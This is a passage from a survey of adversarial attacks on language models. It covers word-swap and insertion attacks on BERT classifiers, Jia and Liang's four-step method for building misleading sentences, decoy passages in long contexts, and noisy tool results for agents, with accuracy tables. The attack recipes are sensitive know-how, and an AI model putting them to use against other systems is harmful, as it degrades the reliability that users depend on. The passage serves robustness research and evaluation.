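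On IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler did. It needed 454 queries per review, less than half as many as TextFooler, and changed 4.4% of the words instead of 6.1%. The attack worked better when it started with the most important words. On sentence pairs from MultiNLI, that order reduced accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 20.2% for random order and 27.2% when the attack started with the least important words.

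Fluent replacements can still change the correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues found that human accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on altered film reviews and from 90% to 70% on altered sentence pairs. Hauser and colleagues' stricter ratings, described earlier, were far less favourable.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also uses BERT's suggestions, but blanks out the original word first. In "the food was good", BERT may then suggest "bad", so the method rejects a candidate if a separate program finds the new sentence too unlike the old one. The method can also insert a blank next to an important word and let BERT fill it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

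| Attack | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, BERT | MR, LSTM | MR, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 85.0 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| TextFooler | 20.0 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| BAE, replacing words | 22.0 | 46.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 |
| BAE, inserting words | 23.0 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 32.1 |
| BAE, replacing and inserting | 5.0 | 16.0 | 7.5 | 19.2 |

BERT kept more accuracy than the LSTM under every attack. Replacing words with ones predicted by BERT was less effective against BERT than using TextFooler's synonyms. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the classifier and the attacker started from the same pre-trained parameters, so words the attacker assigns a high probability may not affect the classifier much.

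An attack can fool BERT by only inserting words. One attack changed the favourable review "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT classified the new version as unfavourable, although two of the three added words, "lovely" and "pleasant", are positive.

### Inserting whole phrases

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) inserts longer phrases, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". It uses grammar rules to find places where a phrase can go and a network trained on a large body of text to propose phrases. It then searches for phrases that lower the target model's confidence in the correct label. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 92.0% to 16.4% on IMDB and from 90.7% to 27.2% on SNLI. BERT did well on unedited texts of the same length as the expanded ones, so the extra length doesn't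 explain the errors.

Protection against word swaps didn't carry over to insertions. Shao and colleagues tested a convolutional network trained for certified robustness to word swaps. Under TextFooler, its accuracy on IMDB was 10.0%, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary convolutional network. But with inserted phrases, its accuracy was 6.6%, lower than the ordinary network's 10.9%. Training another model on 80,000 TextFooler examples raised its accuracy under inserted phrases only from 23.8% to 24.1%.

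Human accuracy on the expanded reviews was 84.5%, compared with 88.0% on the originals, so most of BERT's errors were probably real.

Rewording also affects other classifiers, and detectors of machine-written text remain sensitive to it.

### Sentences that resemble the answer

The attacks so far mostly try to make a model react to a change that shouldn't matter. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested the opposite weakness, which they call overstability: treating two sentences alike when a small difference between them changes the meaning. They added a misleading sentence to the end of a Wikipedia passage and asked the original question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they made the sentence in four steps:

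1. Change important words in the question, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five people each correct the grammar, and discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

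This gives up to five versions of the sentence. The random test uses one of them, while the searched test tries them all on the model and keeps the most harmful one. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Reader | No added sentence | One random version | Most harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

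A random version alone lowered the models' scores by about 29 points, and searching among the versions lowered them by another 10. Typos and synonym swaps usually do much less damage without a search.

The human scores also show a problem with worst-case tests: taking the worst of several attempts picks out the occasional mistakes people make on any question. Someone with an independent 5% chance of error on each attempt would get at least one of five wrong 23% of the time, even if the text never changed. Consistent with this, when people went wrong after a sentence was added, they took their answer from that sentence only 27.3% of the time. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely did so in 96.6% of such cases.

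Inserted nonsense can also mislead models if an attacker searches for effective words. Ten-word strings, built by trying common words and words from the question, cut the average score of those four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Strings built from common words alone cut it only to 46.1, so using words from the question made the strings much more harmful, even when they didn't form a sentence.

Training one model on misleading sentences taught it to avoid their pattern rather than to read more carefully. Its score on the searched test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but was only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers.

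These models came before BERT, whose performance fell less in a similar later test by Aspillaga and colleagues. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained a BERT model against small, gradient-chosen changes to its input vectors. The model did better on the misleading sentences, but mainly because its accuracy on ordinary passages was already high.

### Why a false lead is harder to ignore than filler

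A word such as "um" has little to do with any question, so a model can learn to give it little weight wherever it occurs. But a misleading sentence contains the names and phrases that normally indicate a relevant passage. To reject it, the model has to distinguish "NBC" from "ABC" or detect that the statement is about a different year. Tolerating altered words doesn't help, since the altered word is the only evidence that the sentence is irrelevant.

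A simplified attention calculation shows the difference. An attention layer gives each passage a score and a weight proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the correct passage scores 6 and each of 50 irrelevant passages scores 0. The correct passage gets

e^6 / (e^6 + 50) = 89%

of the weight. If one of the 50 is a decoy that also scores 6, the correct passage's share falls to 47%. With two such decoys, it is 32%. One good decoy therefore takes far more attention than 50 pieces of filler.

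*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a retrieval test with 50 distractors. Accuracy was 100% when none of the distractors was easily confused with the target, 67% when one was, and 33% when two were. Each condition had only 15 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall from 15 correct answers to five is too large to plausibly be chance.

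The first few misleading passages also seem to reduce accuracy more than later ones do. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) replaced a growing share of the filler in long texts with passages that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. In most tests, the first tenth of these passages caused more than a tenth of the total loss in accuracy.

Attention can't fully explain why misleading text does harm, because Zhu and colleagues found that misspelled words in an irrelevant passage drew attention but did little harm. Misleading text also gives the model something it can use as an answer.

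### Do reasoning models ignore irrelevant information?

Several reasoning models do very well on logic problems. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of rules and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. They then added rules that mentioned some of the same properties but couldn't change any of the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No extra rules | 20 extra rules |
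|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 76.7 | 50.4 |

Reasoning cut DeepSeek's accuracy loss from 21.5 points to 2.6 and GPT-5.4's from 13.4 to 1.7, but Qwen3 32B lost 26 points with reasoning on. Zheng and colleagues ruled out extra length as the cause, since 600 tokens of neutral padding left Qwen's accuracy at 75.7%.

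*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on four-step deductions and found that most open models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 answered every question correctly with 128 rules. DeepSeek-R1 14B, another reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64, while two larger models without special reasoning training made no errors with 128.

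Reasoning didn't reliably protect models from distracting text in a test on economics. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passages, which typically added 37 words to a 226-word problem, lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, from about 59% to 46%. Thirty-seven of the models did worse, and the other improved by 0.2 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reliably reduce the loss from the added passage.

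The models also rated the problems as easier, on average, when they contained the irrelevant passage. Akimitsu argues that such a passage can lead a model to the wrong kind of solution before it starts the arithmetic. Reasoning may have helped more with the logic problems because a model can check each rule against the others. The economics study did not test neutral padding, however, so some of the loss could come from the added length.

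### Misleading information from tools

An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as search or booking systems, has to rely on what those tools return. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add noise to either users' messages or tool results. User noise included vague or contradictory instructions and irrelevant details. Tool noise included failed calls, missing data, false results and misleading text. Every task had to remain solvable.

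They refined the instructions for generating this noise until the noise harmed one strong agent as much as possible, then used the same instructions for all 24 models. The test is therefore harsher than random noise but milder than searching for the most harmful noise for each model separately. Success rates fell by 20.8% on average.

Tool noise did more damage than user noise. On τ²-Bench, where an agent talks to a simulated user and uses tools, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to infer what a user meant, but not to replace a missing or false fact about the outside world. Failed tool calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise. Redundant information did relatively little damage, which fits the results for filler in simpler tests.

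They conclude that reasoning ability and robustness aren't closely related, and that reasoning models often treat noise as a meaningful clue and build an argument around it. Their results for models with and without reasoning are mixed. On τ²-Bench, reasoning reduced the loss caused by tool noise from 23 points to 16 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 26 to 19 for GLM-4.6, but increased it from 23 to 31 for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max still had a higher success rate under noise with reasoning (56%) than without it (34%), because its success rate without noise was much higher.

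For most models, noise did the most harm in the middle of a task. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer choices left near the end, but are more likely in the middle to accept a false result and base later steps on it.
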